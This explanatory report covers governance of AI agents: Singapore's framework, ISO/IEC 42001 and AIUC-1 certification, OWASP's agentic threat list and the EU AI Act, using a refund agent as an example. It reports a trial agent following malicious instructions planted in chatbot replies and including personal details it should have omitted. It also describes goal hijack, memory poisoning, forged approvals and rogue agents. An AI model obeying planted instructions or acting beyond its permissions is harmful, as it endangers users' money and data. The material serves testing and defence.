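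AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the new guide's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

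On the same day, IMDA named the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing. The AI Verify Foundation, the IMDA subsidiary that runs the scheme, cautions on its *AI Tester Accreditation* page that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is completely safe. The page gives the earlier guide for LLM applications as an example of the guidelines used to assess testers, so an organisation hiring one of the five should ask whether that company's accreditation covers agents.

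### Releasing, monitoring and changing an agent

Even good tests will miss some failures, so IMDA advises releasing an agent in stages. An organisation can start with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, began rolling out AI coding assistants in October 2025. It first limited them to its own staff and to systems with less sensitive data, and blocked connections to external tool servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved servers, then red-teamed these safeguards before starting to expand access to other agencies.

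After release, the organisation should log the agent's actions, starting with high-risk ones such as payments and changes to records. It should decide in advance what triggers an alert and what happens next. A minor alert might wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might stop the agent until someone investigates. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure, and the organisation should use what it learns to improve its tests.

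Version 1.5 also adds advice on managing changes, because a small change to one agent can affect connected agents. A new model, a modified tool, a change in the business or a drop in performance should trigger a review. IMDA suggests a full review for a new model or greater autonomy, and allows a lighter one for minor changes such as prompt refinements.

That last allowance may be too lenient. Lee and colleagues advise developers to repeat safety tests whenever the instructions change. An organisation could follow both recommendations by using a lighter approval process for a new prompt but still rerunning its automated tests.

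### Helping users act responsibly

Customers and others who deal with an agent should be told that it is an agent, what it is authorised to do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if something goes wrong. IMDA wants this notice to appear where the conversation takes place, not only in separate documentation.

Employees who use agents in their own work also need training in how agents fail and how to supervise them. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks. If the refund agent broke down after two years, the shop would need people who still knew how to process a refund by hand.

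### The framework applied to the refund agent

The framework leaves the details to each organisation, and the shop could reasonably apply it as follows.

It would first ask which requests need an agent. A web form could handle a request to return a coat after ten days. The agent would be more useful for unclear messages and complaints that involve several orders. It would also be risky, because it would move money, read personal details and take in text from strangers.

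The shop would then set limits in the software:

- The lookup tool shows only the account of the customer who opened the ticket, and the agent can't edit that account.
- The refund tool pays only to the original payment method and rejects orders delivered more than 30 days ago. It also requires the customer to have pressed a confirmation button, so the agent's word is not enough.
- The $100 limit applies to the total refunded on an order, which prevents the agent from splitting a $400 refund into four payments.
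- The agent has its own identity, and its credentials expire after each conversation. A named manager answers for it, and staff on every shift can switch it off.

Staff would have to approve any refund that took the total above $100. They would also review a customer's third refund in a month, and any message claiming that an employee had already promised money. The reviewer would see the order, the delivery date, the amount, the customer's own words and the reason for the review. If nobody was available, the refund would wait.

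The whole-task test would compare the entry in the payment system with what the agent told the customer, so a promise of $400 would fail even if no money moved. Policy tests would cover deliveries made 30 and 31 days ago, refunds of $100 and $101, and customers who never clearly confirm. To test tool use, the shop would check that the agent found the right account and looked up the order before issuing a refund. To test robustness, the shop could have the payment system make a payment and then return an error, and see whether the agent pays again. Red-teamers would add false approvals and hidden instructions. The shop would run all these tests on a copy of the payment system that cannot move real money. It would write down its pass mark first, then run every case several times with different wording.

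For the first few weeks, the agent would draft refunds and replies for staff to check and send. It could then issue refunds of up to $20 on its own for a small share of customers, and later refunds of up to $100. Before each stage, the shop would decide which results would make it return to the previous stage, such as two refunds to the wrong account. Customers would see a notice that they were dealing with an agent, with a link for contacting a member of staff.

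IMDA does not give a list of required documents, but these steps would leave a trail that an outsider could check:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | Why the shop uses an agent, what could go wrong, the remaining risk and who accepted it |
| Setting limits | The agent's entry in the register, with its owner, tools and permissions, and the refund tool's rules |
| Approving refunds | What each reviewer saw, decided and how long it took, plus results from the deliberately wrong requests |
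| Testing | The version tested, the cases, the number of runs, the pass mark and every failure |
| Releasing and monitoring | The date of each stage, the log of tool calls, and each alert and response |
| Making changes | What changed, who approved it and which tests the shop repeated |

### Three published cases

**Dayos**, which sells software that automates office work, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. It first scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest-risk tier, which the agent handles without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer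 must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos took 45 days to retire the old system and reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. The published account omits the agent's error rate and the audit results, so readers can't tell how well the tiers work. The lowest tier also depends on a narrow idea of reversibility. If the agent gives a password to an impostor, the company can reset it but can't undo what the impostor has already read.

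**City Developments Limited (CDL)**, a Singapore property company, hired an outside firm, Knovel Engineering, to test its agent, which answers employees' questions using internal business data. CDL was worried that the agent might show people information they had no right to see. Knovel tested seven user accounts against four business areas. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about other areas. For example, a property employee might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

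The shop could use the same method by logging in as one customer and asking about another's orders. IMDA's summary describes Knovel's method, but the findings are in a separate write-up, so the summary alone is evidence that CDL commissioned a test but not that the agent passed it.

**Google and three Singapore government agencies** tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser. The trials covered checking government websites, testing chatbots for safety and helping people apply for social assistance. In the social assistance trial, the agent was supposed to leave out personal details that an application didn't need, but in a significant number of cases it included them. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had been given. In the chatbot trial, testers planted malicious instructions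 in a chatbot's replies, and the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses.

These results are the most informative of the three because they include failures and possible causes. They also show that fixed rules can't prevent every failure. A list of approved websites could stop the agent from visiting a malicious address, but no similar rule could decide which personal details are relevant to an application. IMDA suggests addressing that problem with more specific instructions in the prompt.

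### What the case studies say about compliance

Version 1.5 contains 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, plus one that IMDA wrote. They are good evidence that organisations can put the advice into practice, for example by sorting an agent's actions by risk or testing whether it leaks data between users.

The examples submitted to IMDA can't show how many organisations follow the framework. IMDA invited organisations to submit their experiences as practical examples of responsible deployment, and asked that each example ideally demonstrate one part of the framework. Organisations that had skipped testing had little reason to respond. Those that did respond could choose their best agent and describe only what they did well. A detailed account of approval points doesn't show whether the same company tests its agents thoroughly or manages changes to them.

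The case studies are also weak evidence that the framework changed anyone's behaviour. GovTech began its staged release three months before IMDA published version 1.0. IMDA set out to collect good practices that already existed, so when a company's practice matches the framework, the framework may only be describing what the company was already doing.

More than 60 companies gave feedback on the framework, but IMDA does not report how many of them have adopted it. Some contributors also sell related services. Four of the five accredited testers appear in the framework's acknowledgements. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* calls the update a significant step forward, and the law firm discloses that one of its lawyers contributed to it. Such contributors may know the subject well, but their praise is not independent evidence that the framework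 works.

There is even less evidence that the framework reduces harm. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that, as of October, there had been no reported cyberattack on Singapore's government agencies involving an unsupervised AI agent. That covers only one kind of incident in one sector, and does not compare organisations that follow the framework with those that don't. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said in October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that his colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament in November that Singapore was still working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards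 for agents.

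## Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 both offer certification after an outside audit, unlike NIST's and Singapore's frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and its auditors examine procedures and records. AIUC-1, a private standard written by an American start-up, covers particular AI agents, and certification also involves attacking the agent to see how it behaves.

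### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. National bodies issue their own editions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. European standards bodies have also adopted it, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition. Adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the European Union's AI Act.

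ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an **AI management system**, the set of policies, responsibilities and processes that an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can apply the standard, so the online shop and the software company that built its refund agent could each seek a certificate.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover and records this scope. The scope can be a single department. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy, set objectives, provide the resources and name the people responsible.

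The organisation then carries out a risk assessment. It sets criteria for which risks it will accept, identifies its risks, and estimates how likely they are and how they could affect the organisation, individuals and society. A separate impact assessment covers only the consequences for people and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse, and its results feed into the risk assessment. For example, if the shop's agent wrongly denies a customer a refund, the shop loses no money, so a risk assessment limited to the shop's finances would miss the harm to the customer.

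The organisation deals with its risks by choosing controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas, from data quality to relations with suppliers. For example, the organisation should document how it will verify and validate a system, write a deployment plan, and log events at least while the system is in use. None of the 38 mentions prompt injection or limits on an agent's tools, but organisations can add their own controls, such as the shop's $100 refund cap.

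No control in the annex is compulsory. The organisation compares the controls it has chosen with the list and records the result in a **statement of applicability**, which names every control it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The shop could reasonably exclude some controls on training data, because it trains no models. It can also exclude a control if it judges the control unnecessary in its risk assessment, so a careless assessment can lead to a short list of controls.

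Once the system is running, the organisation repeats its assessments at planned intervals and whenever it proposes significant changes. It also runs internal audits with auditors who can be impartial about the work they examine. Senior managers periodically review the audit results, the monitoring data and any trend in failures to meet requirements, which the standard calls nonconformities. The organisation has to correct each nonconformity, look for its cause and check that the correction worked.

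### The documents an auditor asks for

Most of these steps must leave a record. The shop's file might look like this:

| Document | What the shop's version might contain |
|---|---|
| Scope | All customer-service software, including the refund agent |
| AI policy and objectives | The directors' commitments, and a target for wrongful refunds |
| Risk assessment | The method, the criteria for acceptable risk and the results |
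| Impact assessment | Effects on customers, such as a denied refund or a leaked address |
| Statement of applicability | The controls the shop uses or leaves out, with reasons |
| Risk treatment plan | What the shop will do about each risk, and which manager accepted the remainder |
| Evidence of competence | Training records for the staff who run and supervise the agent |
| Operating records | Test criteria and results, the deployment plan and event logs |
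| Monitoring results | Refunds that staff reversed, and complaints |
| Internal audits and management reviews | The audit schedule, the findings and what managers decided |
| Nonconformities | A refund paid on day 31, its cause, the fix and a check of the fix |

The operating records depend partly on which controls the shop has included. The standard does not set a format or length for any of these documents, and a small organisation can keep shorter ones than a large company.

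### How an organisation gets certified

ISO does not certify organisations against its standards. Organisations hire a certification body, and a national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that BSI, a British certifier, was the first to receive accreditation for this standard from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. BSI also has accreditation from the Dutch equivalent. Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. Buyers have reason to check for accreditation, because an unaccredited certifier has not had these checks.

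The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, the auditor looks for evidence that staff do what the documents describe, usually by interviewing them and observing their work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that promotes secure computing, says stage 2 usually takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope.

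Once the organisation has dealt with any nonconformities, the certifier issues a certificate that lasts three years. In the second and third years the auditor returns for a surveillance audit, a shorter check that the system is still working. A fuller audit before the certificate expires renews it for another three years.

### How a certified shop could release a badly tested agent

Suppose the shop decides that its refund agent must handle 90% of test requests correctly. Staff write 50 ordinary requests and run each one once, and the agent handles 46 correctly. A manager accepts the remaining risk and approves the release. Nobody tests for look-alike accounts, hidden instructions or customers who split a claim.

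An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would find a documented test method, a pass mark, a result above it and an approval. All of this could conform to the standard, yet an 8% failure rate would mean 160 failures in a week of 2,000 requests. Even 50 successes in 50 tests would only have supported an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate.

The auditor could object if the pass mark contradicted the shop's own records, for example if the shop had classed wrongful refunds as a severe risk. But the standard sets no pass mark that the auditor could apply instead. Its guidance suggests that organisations define acceptable error rates and test the whole system as well as its parts, but lets them choose the rates and the number of tests. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page about the company's own certification, also notes that the standard mandates no specific AI controls.

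The shop's choice of scope could also hide the problem. A genuine certificate could cover its product-recommendation system but not the refund agent. If only the software company has a certificate, the auditor has examined how that company manages its AI, not how the shop set up the refund tool. Auditors also work from samples, so a company with dozens of AI systems may pass without anyone reviewing the records for a particular agent.

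The main argument for certifying management systems is that they correct mistakes over time. The shop must monitor its controls, investigate failures and fix their causes, and the auditor returns in a year to check whether it did. This is an advantage over a single test before release, but it helps only if the shop notices its failures, and a customer who receives someone else's $90 may not report it.

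### AIUC-1's requirements for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the complete requirements from the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1. AIUC sent the response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

That release has 51 active requirements. Eight concern data and privacy, such as keeping one customer's data from reaching another. Ten concern security, including unauthorised actions by the agent and attacks through its inputs. Twelve cover safety, including defining the agent's risks and testing it internally before deployment. Four cover reliability, 15 cover accountability, and two cover misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

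AIUC divides each requirement into controls a company should have and controls it may add. Under the requirement to restrict unsafe tool calls, for example, the company should allow only approved tools, check the inputs before a call runs, cap the rate and value of transactions, and log every call. It may also require human approval for sensitive actions, which IMDA recommends for payments.

Some whole requirements are also optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to pause or redirect the agent. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs to know which optional requirements the company chose.

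AIUC uses a wrongful refund as an example of what an auditor would examine. The company would show how it configured the tool's permissions and limits, and provide records of tool calls. An outside tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its role. The report would record the acceptance criterion, findings, fixes and retest results. For the shop's agent, this testing would go well beyond the 50 ordinary requests.

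The requirements also cover changes made between audits. A company must list the changes that need formal approval, name someone responsible for each, and test the agent internally before making them. AIUC's examples include choosing a new model, materially altering the agent's main instructions, and any change that raises or lowers test performance by 10% or more.

### Outside tests every three months

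AIUC-1 requires third-party testing at least every three months in six areas: resistance to attack, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, customer-defined risks, invented facts, and tool calls. The audit firm Schellman says the testing uses thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Certification also involves an audit of the company's policies and operational controls, which BSI offers through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

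AIUC conducts the technical tests itself. An AIUC-accredited audit firm assesses the company's controls, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The full audit takes place once a year.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | How an organisation manages AI, within a scope it chooses | A particular agent, which the company chooses |
| Who writes the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
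| Who accredits the auditor | A national accreditation body | AIUC |
| Who tests the agent | The organisation, by its own criteria | The company and AIUC |
| How often outsiders return | Every year | Every three months for tests, every year for the audit |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |

The published AIUC-1 requirements specify how often to test, but not how many attempts to make or what failure rate is too high. Two certified agents could therefore have very different test results, and a buyer would have to read the test reports to find out. For the requirements on cyberattacks and weapons, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser cautions that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements that call for judgement, and advises buyers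 to look closely at the testing behind them.

He also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which one to certify. He advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A shop that bought a certified refund agent and then connected a new payment tool would be running a combination that nobody had tested. AIUC likewise told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has set up and controlled the system properly.

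### Insurance and AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. When it launched, Fortune (2025) described its business as combining standards, audits and liability cover. Its first policy went to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices (TBPN Digest, 2026). The policy covers financial losses from invented facts, leaked data and unauthorised advice. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

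Neely argues that insurance disciplines companies faster than any framework, because an insurer has to put a price on the risk. If the shop's agent often sent money to the wrong people, the insurer should raise the shop's premium or refuse to cover it. This would give the shop a reason to fix the agent even if no regulator looked at it. But an insurer that excludes refunds, or caps its payments at a low figure, has little reason to care how the agent handles refunds.

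AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares it to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to be strict because it would bear the losses on certified agents.

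That reply is strongest for agents that AIUC insures while bearing a substantial share of the losses itself. When a certified but uninsured agent fails, AIUC has earned money from the certificate and pays no claim, though it may lose some of its reputation.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff help a company fix gaps in its controls before AIUC tests them, which adds to the concern. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, a certifier may not consult on a system it certifies. ISO certifiers also take fees from the organisations they audit, and those organisations can shop around for a lenient certifier, but an accreditation body outside the transaction supervises the certifiers.

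AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it had a commercial interest in outside assurance, and recommended that banks be free to use any equivalent method. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". This could happen if many buyers relied on AIUC's own tests and those tests shared a blind spot.

In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC. The partners call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). SOC 2 is a widely used report on a service company's general controls, such as who can access its systems. The partnership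 links AIUC-1 to an established profession, but two of Zeltser's concerns also apply to SOC 2: the company chooses what the audit covers and who performs it.

### The OWASP list of threats to agents

To choose which attacks to try, many testers start from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) released the list, its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025, drawing on the work of hundreds of experts. AIUC maps its controls to the list, but OWASP does not certify agents against it.

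The first item on the list is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes the agent's objective. OWASP cites hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data without their users noticing. The shop's red-team tests, which hide instructions in support tickets, cover one form of this threat.

FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists memory and context poisoning and insecure communication between agents. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on. A tester could tell the refund agent in one conversation that a customer has a $500 allowance, then try to claim it in another. To test communication between agents, the tester could forge an approval from the finance department's agent.

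In human-agent trust exploitation, someone deceives a reviewer into trusting the agent's output and approving a risky action. The shop could test for this by adding a persuasive but false summary to the deliberately wrong requests it uses to test reviewers. The blogger felipepenha summarises the last entry, rogue agents, as covering agents that act outside their limits, including when unsafe behaviour emerges without an attacker.

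OWASP also proposes a design principle of "least agency". The security company Aikido explains this as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. IMDA likewise advises limiting an agent's autonomy as well as its permissions.

Turning the list into tests takes considerable further work. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessments, expands the ten risks into 41 controls in its *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* and links them to specific evaluations. Another company could build easier tests from the same ten risks, so a buyer offered an agent "tested against the OWASP Top 10" should ask for the test cases, the number of attempts and the results. Because the list concentrates on security, the buyer should also ask about ordinary mistakes, such as misreading the 30-day refund rule.

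### How many certificates exist

There is no reliable total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarises certificate counts for 16 management standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. It gives about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001 (quality management) and about 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security).

According to Explore Agentic, the consulting firm BCG announced in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations in the world to get certified. This gives a rough idea of how many organisations had been certified by then, though it is BCG's own claim and hard to check without a complete public register. The number has probably grown since.

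Explore Agentic named ten organisations whose certificates it considered publicly verifiable in April 2026: AWS, IBM, BCG, CrowdStrike, CM.com, Swimlane, Meltwater, Vanta, Kandji and Mimecast. The list is incomplete. Google reports certification for its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, and the AI Governance Handbook adds Anthropic, UiPath and Changi Airport. Explore Agentic names KPMG Australia as the first organisation to be certified, while the Handbook names Anthropic, in January 2025.

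A list of certified companies also doesn't show how widely their certificates differ in scope. IBM's certificate covers its Granite models specifically, not every agent that IBM sells. Companies' disclosures about their agents, collected in the 2025 AI Agent Index, are another partial source of names.

The company behind AIUC-1 does not say in its submission to the Financial Stability Board how many certificates it has issued. ElevenLabs is the best-documented customer because of its insurance policy. Certified companies can display an AIUC-1 mark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry only if the registry already lists them, so counting the marks could miss other certified companies.

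### Do certified companies behave differently?

The number of certificates issued doesn't show whether certification changes how companies test and monitor their agents. A company that already tests its agents well and keeps good records will find certification easier, so certified companies would probably look better than others even if certification had changed nothing. A useful study would follow similar companies before and after some of them were certified, and compare how many test cases they ran, how often their agents failed in use and how quickly staff noticed.

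AIUC is well placed to supply part of that evidence because it can hold quarterly test results and insurance claims for the same agents. If it published both, outsiders could see whether agents that did well in the tests later caused smaller losses. They would still need data on uncertified agents to judge whether certification itself reduced losses.

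## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act is a European Union law adopted in 2024 that takes effect in stages until 2028. Unlike the frameworks and certificates covered so far, it is binding. Companies based elsewhere must also comply if they offer AI in the EU, and regulators can fine those that don't.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, and that the agent as a whole usually counts as an "AI system". Under the Act, the model's developer has duties for the model, while the company that built the agent has duties that depend on how the agent is used and are heaviest for uses classed as high-risk. Separate transparency rules cover agents that interact with people or generate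 content, and the Act's bans on certain practices also apply to agents.

### Two agents with different duties

Suppose the software company that built the online shop's refund agent uses the same model and scaffolding to build a recruitment agent. The new agent reads job applications, ranks the candidates and invites the top five to an interview.

The company must design the refund agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes that the Commission's guidance on this rule gives agents as an example. The Commission published the final, non-binding guidelines on 20 July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The company must also avoid the practices the Act bans. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities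 particularly relevant to agents, and says complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design.

The Act does not require the company to test whether the refund agent pays the right customer, or to cap how much it can pay. Consumer and data-protection law may still make someone liable for a wrong refund or a leaked address.

The recruitment agent is high-risk because Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses, includes selecting job candidates. The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. A tool that converts applications to a standard layout might therefore be exempt, but an agent that ranks applicants by suitability would not be.

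Under the Act, an agent's classification depends first on what the agent is for. The recruitment agent would therefore be high-risk even if it only drafted a ranking for a manager to check, while the refund agent would not be, even if it moved money without supervision. Under IMDA's framework, the refund agent's risk would depend partly on its access to payments and whether anyone could undo them.

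### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to begin applying that August, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to the technical standards, the system for assessing conformity and the Commission's guidelines being unfinished.

| Date | What begins to apply |
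|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
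| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The last two dates and the new bans come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The deadline for older models comes from *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

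As of December 2026, developers of recruitment agents do not yet have to compile a technical file or assess their agents' conformity, so the absence of such files is not evidence of whether they will comply once the duties apply.

### What the developer of a high-risk agent must write down

Article 9 of the Act requires the developer to run and document a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Any risk that remains must be one the developer judges acceptable. The recruitment agent might rank women lower than equally qualified men, misread an unusual career history, or follow an instruction an applicant has hidden in a CV. The developer would record each risk, the measures it took and why it accepted the remaining risk.

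The developer must test the agent before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined. NIST's framework makes setting thresholds in advance optional. The Act also lets the developer choose the thresholds, but the developer must explain in its documentation why its metrics suit the system's purpose, which at least gives a regulator an explanation to challenge.

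Other articles add requirements for data, accuracy and security. If the developer trains a model, the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the developer must check it for biases. The system must also withstand errors and attempts to manipulate it.

The evidence goes into the technical file, which Annex IV describes. For the recruitment agent, it might contain the following:

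| Part of the file | What the developer would write down |
|---|---|
| General description | The agent's purpose, its version and the software it connects to |
| Design and development | Whose model it uses, how the scaffolding works, and the main choices and assumptions |
| Data | The origin of the training and test data, how staff selected them and how they checked for bias |
| Testing | The metrics and results, with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
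| Security | Defences against attacks such as hidden instructions in CVs |
| Limits and oversight | Accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable failures, and what recruiters need in order to interpret a ranking |
| Risk management | The risks, the measures taken and the remaining risk |
| Changes | Changes over the agent's life, including any the developer planned in advance |
| Standards and declaration | The standards applied, or the alternatives used, and the signed declaration of conformity |
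| Monitoring plan | How the developer will collect and review evidence after release |

The developer must complete the file before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. The 2026 amendments simplify documentation for small and some medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The agent must also log events automatically, to help trace risky situations and monitor its operation. The Act does not list the events an agent should record. A useful log for this agent would show the model version, the application it read, each tool call, the ranking and any change a recruiter made. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

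Human oversight is partly a design requirement. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which IMDA warns about too. The developer explains these oversight measures in instructions for the deployer, which must assign competent staff to carry them out.

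Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This requirement mainly applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers, so it could cover a city council's recruitment agent but not the online shop's. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a template for these assessments and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

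### Who checks a high-risk agent

Before release, the developer must complete a conformity assessment. For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the developer does this itself, checking its quality-management system and technical file, and whether it developed the agent as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product.

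A recruitment agent could therefore meet the Act's requirements without any outsider testing it before release. AIUC-1 certification requires more outside testing but is voluntary. The law's advantage is that an authority can later demand the file and penalise a developer whose evidence is inadequate.

A substantial change to the agent requires a new assessment. A change does not count as substantial if the developer planned for it in the original assessment and described it in the file. For example, the developer could specify in advance how it would test and approve monthly updates to the agent's instructions. An unplanned replacement of the underlying model would be much more likely to require a new assessment.

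**Harmonised standards** are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical detail. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The first, prEN 18286, was still a draft under public consultation in spring 2026, according to Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*. It covers quality management, so even the final version will not specify how often a recruitment agent may misjudge an applicant. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues consider ISO/IEC 42001 certification the best available sign of diligence, but it does not provide the technical evidence that the Act requires.

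In July 2026, alongside the amendments, the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to the model inside both agents. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The software company could use the model's documentation in the recruitment agent's technical file, but it would still have to test its own scaffolding and tools.

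Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

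Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code gives signatories a "presumption of conformity". The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes the weaker claim that the code is an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance. Under the Act, only harmonised standards create the legal presumption.

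The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that the code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, not AI systems. Signatories must write a safety framework, similar to the policies that leading AI companies already publish, and set the level of risk at which they would not proceed. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

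When signatories evaluate a model, they must try to bring out everything it can do, including anything it may be hiding. Their methods must match both the resources of a likely attacker and the way people will use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists scaffolding, tools and extra computing time among the things testers may need to adapt. A developer that expects customers to build agents should therefore not test the model only in chat. The code does not require the developer to test every customer's agent, which would be impossible.

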